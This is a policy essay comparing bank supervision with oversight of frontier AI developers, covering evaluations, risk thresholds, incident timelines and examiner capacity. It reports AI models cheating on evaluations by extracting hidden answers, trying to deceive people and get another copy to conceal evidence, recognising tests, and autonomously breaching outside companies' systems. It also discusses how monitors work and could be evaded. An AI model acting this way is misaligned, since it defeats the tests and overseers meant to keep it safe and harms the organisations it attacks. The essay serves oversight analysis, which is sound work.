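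In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure taken from the model itself. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*, the company published figures for how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and suggested using the results to pace AI development. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity is how unsure it is about what comes next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The unit is precise, but developers would have to test their models on the same text to compare them, and nobody knows what perplexity makes a model dangerous. The figure also leaves out later training, when models such as o1 learned to reason at length.

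### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon comes closest to a common scale for capability. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and uses their successful attempts to estimate how long each task takes a person. It then runs an AI model six times on every task. Models tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve of this form:

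p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

A model with a two-hour time horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours or do every job that takes a person that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work because a computer has to be able to score them.

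Equal multiples of an AI time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, estimated that a systematic error in these times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A supervisor could therefore rely on time horizons more for tracking the speed of progress than for setting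 a minimum or maximum for one model.

Comparisons between developers are just as rough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a copy of METR's data from October 2026, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at about 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6). The intervals overlap so much that an examiner could not say which model was ahead. METR also doesn't promise to test every important model, and in the summer of 2026 it had not published a figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

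METR had a worse problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts a model as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes raised it beyond 270 hours, although METR considers its tasks unreliable above 16 hours. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the highest capital ratio in the Basel Committee's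 study of banks' models was 1.5 times the lowest.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. This judgement was reasonable, but METR could not have made it from the time horizon alone. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR said that it had not changed any conclusion after OpenAI's review, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

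In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relayed an MIT Technology Review story, reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

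Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI that the tasks it can handle in real work are far shorter than benchmarks imply. He makes a good case that the horizon overstates how much ordinary work AI can take over. That would not necessarily reassure a supervisor, because breaking into a computer system is closer to METR's tasks than most office work is. An attempt either succeeds or fails, so a model can check its own progress.

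### Capability is only part of risk

A capability evaluation shows what a model can do when testers try to elicit its abilities. The risk also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work, whether thieves could copy it, what it tends to do without being asked, and how well potential targets such as hospitals and power companies can defend themselves. A capital ratio compares a bank's protection with its risks, but the time horizon measures only part of the risk from a model and none of the protection against it.

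In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers (programs that screen a model's use for dangerous content) had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then raised its rating of the past risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". The models' abilities had not changed, so a supervisor who followed only capability scores would have had no reason to revise the risk rating.

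A model's tendencies are harder to measure than its capabilities. METR concentrated on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities because it thinks they are still the main limit on how much damage a model outside human control could do, but it expects tendencies to matter more as models improve. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of the behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

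A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it than elsewhere, which makes a good result less reassuring. Bank examiners don't face this difficulty with loans, because examining a loan does not change how it performs. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and concluded that no test before release can show whether a model has merely become better at evading a developer's monitoring. To find out, an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Tests before release might otherwise have replaced embedded examiners, so their failure is one of the better arguments for having such examiners.

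### Thresholds that each company writes

Developers try to connect ability with harm in their safety policies by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2).

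OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own thresholds, so the thresholds don't match. Both have one for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level was for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. A developer could be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI also has thresholds for cyberattacks, which Anthropic leaves out of the main categories in its August report. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called that omission odd and noted that Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold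 definitions in more detail.

Events in 2026 showed how hard it is to tell when a company has crossed such a threshold. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached the AI research threshold. On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on private data. The review accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

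Anthropic gave two more answers within a week. On 9 November it wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, although it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole. A bank does not have this latitude, because its CET1 ratio puts it in a legal category based on the capital it has, regardless of what it expects to earn next year.

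The measurement was also too imprecise to show whether the threshold of two had been crossed. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that its range ran from 1.3 to 3 times. Benchmark scores gave a similar figure, 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR asked staff how much the best internal model helped them, the average answer was around twelvefold. Part of the gap between 12 and 2 may be optimism, and part may be that speeding up one person's tasks does not speed up a whole research programme equally. Either way, an examiner could not use the staff figure to measure pace.

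Other researchers can't easily settle the question. According to the redaction note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. His argument is plausible, and it would apply equally to much of what a government supervisor learned.

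### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to write them. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws. The approach suits AI because the developer can combine capability tests, safeguards and monitoring without reducing them to one number.

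Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases. In February 2026, the company argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR examined the argument using private material and wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An outside reviewer with enough access can therefore find a weak argument and press a company to improve it, much as a bank examiner does when a bank poorly explains how it approves loans.

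Developers still state their final judgement in words. The 186-page August report rates each main danger as "very low" or "low". According to rud.is, Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy to show further gains. In thezvi's view, Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points but did not change its conclusions. Two developers could both write "low" and mean quite different things, and readers would have no way to compare the ratings.

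Risk labels have misled bank regulators before. Michael Hsu, who led the OCC until February 2025, recalls in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that markets and regulators in the early 2000s treated everything rated AAA as low risk. The rating covered both ordinary company bonds and complex securities that repackaged risky debts, and hiding that difference helped cause the 2008 crisis. Hsu warns banks that use AI against forcing it into existing categories. He says the usual methods for validating a bank's statistical models do not work on AI models, and that evaluations are a different technique, though they look similar. A supervisor of AI developers could make the same mistake by treating a "low" risk rating in a safety case as if it were a passing capital ratio.

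### Risk as a probability or a sum of money

A few researchers have tried to measure harm directly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With mandatory screening of DNA orders and tighter control of models, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Unlike capability scores, these figures measure the danger and the effect of safeguards in the same unit, the annual probability of such an epidemic.

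They are also guesses about an event with almost no history. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030, but testing suggested that a model had already reached it. Banks make thousands of loans, and enough default each year to show whether the risk estimates were accurate. Checking a 1.5% annual chance of an epidemic this way would mean waiting for an epidemic to happen.

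Cyberattacks are more common, so they allow a calculation that looks more like a bank's. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published models of nine kinds of attack in late 2025. Its researchers estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage, and tied the estimates to benchmark scores. In simplified form:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

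Suppose 500 criminals each launch 20 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attacks and their success rate, the loss rises to $800 million. But if each of the four original inputs could be wrong by a factor of two, the $200 million estimate could be anywhere from $12.5 million to $3.2 billion. Errors of that size are plausible because SaferAI drew its inputs from human experts and from language models that stood in for experts.

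An examiner could still use the calculation to ask which input a developer's safeguards are meant to reduce, and by how much, but it would be a poor basis for a legal limit. Even the American bank agencies, which have far more data on bank failures than anyone has on AI disasters, declined to define "likely" harm numerically.

### An AI stress test

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook and a fellow at the Brookings Institution, wants to borrow stress tests as well as examiners from bank supervision. He argues that AI systems would endanger the whole economy if they gained control of power grids, payment systems or transport. Under his proposal, examiners would give each developer a scenario of this kind that it had not seen before, and the company would have to show that its staff could manually override the system or shut it down.

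Hughes says the Federal Reserve keeps its stress test scenarios secret so that banks can't rehearse, although the Fed now releases them. Secrecy would make more sense for an AI test than for a bank test. A bank that knows the scenario can reduce its holdings of assets that would do badly in it, which at least makes the bank safer in that scenario. A developer that knows which shutdown will be tested could prepare for that one and learn little about any other.

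Examiners could write plausible scenarios, but they lack a model for estimating the losses. The Fed can estimate credit card losses at 10% unemployment because it has records from earlier recessions. No such record exists for an AI agent that has taken over part of a power grid, and the damage would depend mostly on the grid. Hughes avoids the problem by asking whether staff can regain control, so his proposal is closer to a fire drill than to a bank's stress test.

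A drill can have a pass mark, such as cutting off every running copy of a model within ten minutes, but the right number is hard to choose. Ten minutes may be ample for an agent sending unwanted emails and far too long for one shutting down hospital computers. Staff also have to notice that something is wrong before they can use the switch, so a useful drill would start without telling them. The Fed uses a bank's stress test result to set its capital buffer. A developer that took 30 minutes instead of ten would have a fault to correct, but there would be no formula for turning that delay into a required amount of extra protection.

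The British "AI stress tests" are meant for banks and other financial firms rather than AI developers. A parliamentary committee asked financial regulators to run them, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank is testing whether AI could cause "herding" in markets, which would deepen a sell-off. The losses would be falls in market prices, which the Bank knows how to measure. The method works because the losses fall on financial firms, so it would not carry over to a developer whose model might help someone make a weapon.

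### Whether missing measures favour discretion

Supporters of supervision can use the lack of measures as an argument for it. A fixed rule needs a quantity to limit, and every quantity proposed so far either is a poor guide to harm or depends on someone's judgement. Wills argued that, because of uncertainty, officials should watch and learn before they write strict rules, and the measurements of 2026 strengthen his argument. The time horizon became unreliable just as models became more worrying. METR learned more from 11 weeks of interviews and internal data than it could have from any published score, and it could change its questions along the way.

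Some fixed rules don't need a measure of risk. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days, because AI may soon be able to build its own successor. A day is the same length at every company, though the rule would impose the same wait on a harmless model as on a dangerous one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders could not verify a pause. Anthropic says it moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, and only the company's own documents show either date. An examiner with access to the training systems could check, so even this rule would work better with some supervision.

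The counterargument is that discretion is hard to check or contest without an agreed measure. A bank that thinks an examiner is unfair can point to its capital and compare itself with rivals. A developer told to delay a model would have no agreed figure to cite in its defence. The public would also struggle to spot regulatory capture, since a supervisor that approved everything could say it had looked carefully and found the risks low. METR and Anthropic both had access to private data and still gave different answers about the same threshold. A court reviewing a supervisor's decision would have less information than either of them.

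This objection is stronger against some supervisory powers than others. A demand for logs or test results costs a developer fairly little if the suspicion behind it is wrong, so a supervisor can justify it without a measure of risk. An order to stop training could cost billions of dollars and needs stronger justification. The supervisor could at least be required to publish its reasons in general terms, ask every frontier developer the same question, and allow an appeal to specialists who can see the confidential evidence. None of these safeguards requires a numerical measure of risk, and together they would make it harder to treat two companies differently without explanation.

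AI developers can therefore still be compared with banks despite having no capital ratio, but their supervisor's first job is different. Bank examiners inherited most of their measures, and AI examiners would have to help develop new ones. AI examiners could begin by requiring every developer to run the same evaluations under the same conditions, with the same rule for scoring cheating, and to report the results privately. After a few rounds, the supervisor would know which results had predicted real incidents. Until then, the supervisor would have good reason to ask more questions after a bad score, and couldn't treat a good score as a reason to stop.

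## How quickly examiners work and how quickly AI developers move

Bank supervisors plan their work a year at a time. Michael Hsu, a former head of the OCC, wrote in a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre that this worked reasonably well because banking "did not change all that much" for a long time. AI developers replace their best models every few months, and some dangers appear while a model is still inside the company.

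### The bank calendar

US law requires a full examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small and healthy. Embedded examiners at the largest banks spread this work over the year in a series of narrower examinations. According to Hsu, each of these can take a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks, so the biggest examinations use about 144 weeks of staff time. Examiners request documents, ask the bank follow-up questions, and draft and redraft a report that has to support every judgement with analysis. Hsu thinks this structure keeps the work consistent and makes it hard to cut corners, but also stops supervisors from giving a small problem a quick look.

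Banks can take much longer to fix the problems examiners find, because the banks propose their own timetables. Silicon Valley Bank still had many unresolved findings when it failed, 16 months after examiners criticised its cash management. The Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo's growth lasted seven years.

A new rule usually takes a year or more. The OCC and FDIC proposed their rule on supervisory findings in October 2025, and it took effect 13 months later. US agencies did not propose rules to carry out the Basel Committee's 2017 capital agreement until 2023.

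### How often the leading model changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until 29 February 2024. Another 17 models had led it by June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

The average tenure is also seven weeks. The first of the 17 took the lead on 29 February 2024 and the last on 23 April 2026, which is 16 changes in 784 days, or one every 49 days. The number of changes to expect during an examination is its length divided by 49 days:

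- Six-week examination: 42 ÷ 49 ≈ 0.9 changes
- Twelve-week examination: 84 ÷ 49 ≈ 1.7 changes
- One annual planning cycle: 365 ÷ 49 ≈ 7.4 changes

For example, a twelve-week examination that began on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, would have ended on 5 March 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. In between, three other models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, passed GPT-5.2 Pro, though Google's never took the lead. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 3.2 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro. This matches the trend Epoch AI found, in which the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 3.2 points every twelve weeks.

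These changes of leader can be very small. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change, and the first two models to pass GPT-5.2 Pro, both released on 5 February, were 0.3 points apart. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.4 Pro runs from about 155 to 165, so the index moves less in twelve weeks than the margin of error on one model. Examiners would usually fail to finish studying the best model before a better one arrived, but this does not mean that AI becomes 1.7 times more dangerous during an examination, or that an examiner's work is worthless as soon as a rival takes the lead.

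An embedded examiner would care more about one company's releases. The table lists some of the main OpenAI and Anthropic models, with release dates from Epoch AI's data.

| Developer | Model | Release date | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
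| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |

The pace was similar in the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra, then less than eleven weeks old, with GPT-6.2 Astra.

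Older abilities also become cheaper. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) compared the models on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra, at $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. If examiners had started a twelve-week study of GPT-6 Astra on its release day, OpenAI would have been selling similar general ability for about a sixth of the price before they finished. They would then have to test whether the cheaper model was as good at dangerous tasks, which a general index doesn't measure.

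Some of what examiners learn stays useful after a model is retired. Who can start a training run, which alerts wake an engineer at night and which manager can overrule a safety team may stay the same through several releases. A supervisor who studies these arrangements can work at something closer to a bank examiner's pace, although developers change them too, sometimes within weeks of an accident.

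### Why release is too late

A reckless mortgage causes losses only after the bank starts lending, so an examiner who reviews it before launch is in time to prevent them. An AI model can do damage earlier, while its developer is still training or testing it, if it has tools and finds a way to reach other people's computers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model with advanced hacking skills could do severe harm. People could misuse it, or the model could take actions that nobody authorised. Checks at release can deal with much of the first danger, since most criminals cannot use a model before then. OpenAI acknowledges that the second danger applies to internal development as well as to public use.

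OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. A requirement for approval before each release, like the one in Schiff's MONITOR Act, would not have led officials to examine it. OpenAI was running both the prototype and the other model it named, GPT-5.6 Sol, with weaker safeguards than its products have, to measure their maximum capabilities. Even a careful examination of the public version of Sol would have missed the weaker safeguards.

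A model can also have a dangerous ability for weeks before its release. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and had not released the model by 1 September. Wills thinks a supervisor could use this interval to learn of new abilities that a developer had not announced, and could delay the release so that institutions on which public safety depends had time to prepare.

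Examiners with access to the company would still need to work out where to look. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor all of the other runs in which a model could use tools. The Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation, so examiners who accepted the company's ranking of risks might have spent the early summer looking elsewhere.

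### The summer of 2026

The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case of how long a developer can take to notice a serious failure. Most of the dates below come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and those for the pause and the restart come from OpenAI's statements.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 8 July |
|---|---|---|
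| 8 July | The main attack begins | 0 |
| 11–13 July | The attack is at its peak | 3–5 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 8 |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert | 11 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | 12 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this | 13 |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training | 41 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups publish reports | 49 |
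| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run it had held back | 51 |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

The attack had ended a week before OpenAI understood its part in it. If a bank-style examination had started on 8 July, it would have ended between 19 August and 30 September. Examiners could have established what happened but could not have stopped the attack.

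The outside investigation was quicker than most bank examinations. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their 91-page analysis 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and the lead-up began in May. A supervisor could have chosen the dates itself and demanded the earlier records.

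Even slow supervision might have helped, because the events that led to the breach were under way at least five weeks before the main attack. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Examiners working inside the company in May or June could have asked how, and how soon, staff would learn that a model had reached the internet during a test. They could have found the answer unsatisfactory without predicting the attack. They might not have asked, though, given that Silicon Valley Bank's examiners concentrated on the wrong questions.

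A supervisor might also have uncovered other incidents sooner. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. A horizontal examination, in which the supervisor tells every developer to search its logs for the same kind of event, would not have depended on Anthropic deciding to look.

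Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public learned of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents only because the companies disclosed them. They want Congress to license independent verification organisations, as the FRONTIER Act would. Those organisations could catch a weak safety plan, but they would also need a continuing right to read a developer's logs to catch an incident it had missed or hidden. That right would make them much more like bank examiners.

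Prompt reporting rules would have done little to shorten the 12-day delay, which came before OpenAI found out about its agents on 20 July. American banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious computer-security incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so it would probably have met that deadline.

### How much faster supervision could become

Wills argues that supervisors can adapt without waiting for new rules. They can change what they ask as they learn, start with informal guidance and demand more if a company does not respond. This is an advantage over legislation. Congress had passed no frontier AI law by December, and even the SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months. But being faster than Congress won't be enough, because an AI supervisor has to keep up with developers.

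Hsu's proposals for banks would remove some of the delay. He would replace annual planning with continuous planning and focus more of the work on what has changed. He would also reserve full examinations for serious risks. For the rest, software would check routine documents, and examiners would follow a bank's risk reports and internal audits as they came in. At an AI developer, software might confirm that the required evaluations had been run on each new model, and examiners might read incident reports daily.

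In a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Jón Danielsson, a co-director of the centre, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada expect AI to compress financial crises from days or weeks into minutes or hours, and think periodic reports and inspections will be too slow. They want the supervisor's AI to communicate directly with the bank's AI and test how it would respond to events. They would also automate some emergency lending, because a committee might meet too late. A supervisor of AI developers could similarly test each new internal version of a model through a direct connection, although the results would be less reliable if the model recognised the tests.

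OpenAI's new monitoring suggests how quickly a company can respond to problems internally. Detectors examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is much faster than 12 days, but these are targets, and OpenAI has not published how often it meets them.

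With a live feed of these alerts, a supervisor would learn of incidents almost as soon as the company did, but would also miss anything the company's detectors missed. In July, the first alert came on the eleventh day, so a feed would have informed the supervisor six days after the attack peaked and two days before the public announcement. An examiner would also need access to the raw logs, and would have to check periodically whether the detectors were missing things.

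OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, which is enough to tempt developers to do less of it. A developer that skipped monitoring could use that computing power for research or products, so careful companies have a reason to want their rivals examined too. A supervisor could compare how much of each company's activity is monitored and how long staff take to respond, much as bank examiners compare how several banks approve loans.

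Some supporters of the analogy reply that banks can also collapse within days, as Silicon Valley Bank did, and that nobody considers this a reason to abandon bank supervision. They are right that speed alone doesn't invalidate the analogy. Bank supervisors have never been able to act faster than a run on deposits, so they rely on preparations made earlier, such as capital and easily sold assets, and on a central bank that can lend at short notice. The dangers inside Silicon Valley Bank built up over more than a year, so examiners had time to act, though they used it badly.

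For an AI developer, the equivalent preparations would be test environments with no route to the internet, monitoring that alerts staff at any hour, and a rehearsed way to stop a model. A supervisor could check all of these at the pace of a bank examination. But a bank can see from its accounts that it is short of capital, while a developer may not learn that its test environment leaks until a model gets out.

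### Acting on incomplete evidence

A supervisor who must finish an examination before issuing an order will usually be too late to stop a fast incident. Banking law partly solves this problem with temporary orders. When a bank contests a cease-and-desist order, the agency normally has to hold a hearing before issuing it, 30 to 60 days after serving notice. If the bank's conduct is likely to cause serious damage before then, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend it.

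An AI supervisor would need a similar power over training runs, evaluations and internal deployment. An order could start broad and then narrow. OpenAI did roughly this after the July breach. It paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and then decided case by case what could resume. The company says its tighter security has come at "great cost and delays to frontier research", so officials would need to keep such orders short and lift them in stages.

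How much evidence supervisors should require before acting depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose pausing one group of tests costs a developer $2 million, and the incident it might prevent would cost $200 million. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of the incident is above 1%. But if a supervisor acted every time the chance was 1%, about 99 of every 100 pauses would be unnecessary. Developers would complain to members of Congress about the unnecessary pauses, and nobody could prove that the other one had prevented an incident. Bank examiners already face this kind of pressure and often respond by delaying action.

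Pausing by default can reduce the pressure. Under OpenAI's own rule, staff must pause after a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. Legislators could make that rule binding on every frontier developer, as they made some consequences of low capital automatic for banks. Company staff would still carry out the pause, since no outside official could reliably review the evidence in half an hour. The supervisor would approve the rule in advance and check afterwards that staff had followed it.

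Officials would have more time to exercise judgement over the restart. OpenAI resumed its large training run 39 days after it identified its agents, and it made that decision itself. A supervisor could have used that time, which is close to the length of a short bank examination, to examine the new safeguards. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei has asked Congress to impose would be long enough for most examinations of the usual length.

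Under this arrangement, delay would hurt the developer, giving it good reason to answer questions quickly. The supervisor would have less reason to hurry, so the law should set a deadline by which it must approve the restart, extend the hold with written reasons or let the hold lapse. A developer could exploit a short deadline by providing evidence slowly until time ran out, so the clock should start only when the developer has handed over what the supervisor requested.

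Quick decisions are also harder to keep consistent. Hsu writes that before 2008, teams of bank supervisors had a lot of freedom and applied different standards, and many believed their own bank was above average. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank responded with committees and standard procedures, which made the teams more consistent but slower. An AI supervisor could let the team assigned to each company impose a short hold without prior approval, and require colleagues from other teams to review any extension.

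## Who holds the expertise

An examiner who can halt a training run at short notice needs the expertise to judge which runs to halt. Bank supervisors train people over many years to make that kind of judgement, and they can rely on an accounting profession outside their own agencies. In frontier AI, most people with the expertise to be examiners work for the companies they would oversee.

### What a bank examiner can draw on

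A new OCC examiner typically works for several years under experienced colleagues and must pass a commissioning examination. The federal bank agencies run shared courses, and the OCC publishes a handbook in dozens of booklets that list what examiners should request and ask about subjects from farm loans to derivatives.

Other people do much of a bank examiner's work before the examiner arrives. Accounting standards define what a bank must record as a loss, banks file quarterly reports on standard forms, and independent accountants audit the annual accounts of all but the smaller banks. An examiner who doubts a figure can ask how the auditor checked it, and an auditor who approves false accounts can lose the right to practise.

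Examiners can also consult each other. In 2018 the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, an average of 36 per bank, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). Some were "lead experts" who followed one subject across several banks, so a team that met an unfamiliar product could ask someone who had seen it elsewhere.

Bankers still know more about their own business than examiners do. The INSEAD Knowledge article *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* argues that this gap is wider in AI and will probably grow, because financial regulators at least know what kinds of risk to expect.

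### Why expertise has not been enough

Even well-trained examiners can end up serving the banks' interests. GAO lists several ways this regulatory capture can happen. Examiners depend on banks for information, come to share bankers' outlook, and may hope to work for banks later. Some agencies are funded by fees from the firms they oversee, and politicians can pressure any agency. Three investigations since 2009 describe different aspects of the problem.

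William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, commissioned the first review in 2009 to find out why his staff had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He chose David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, to lead it. According to ProPublica's *Inside the New York Fed*, Beim and eight senior staff interviewed dozens of employees and could ask anything, on condition that the results stay secret. His 27-page report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers who weakened findings by seeking consensus. Some employees thought that supervisors deferred too much to banks. One said he had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting. Senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark, and he refused.

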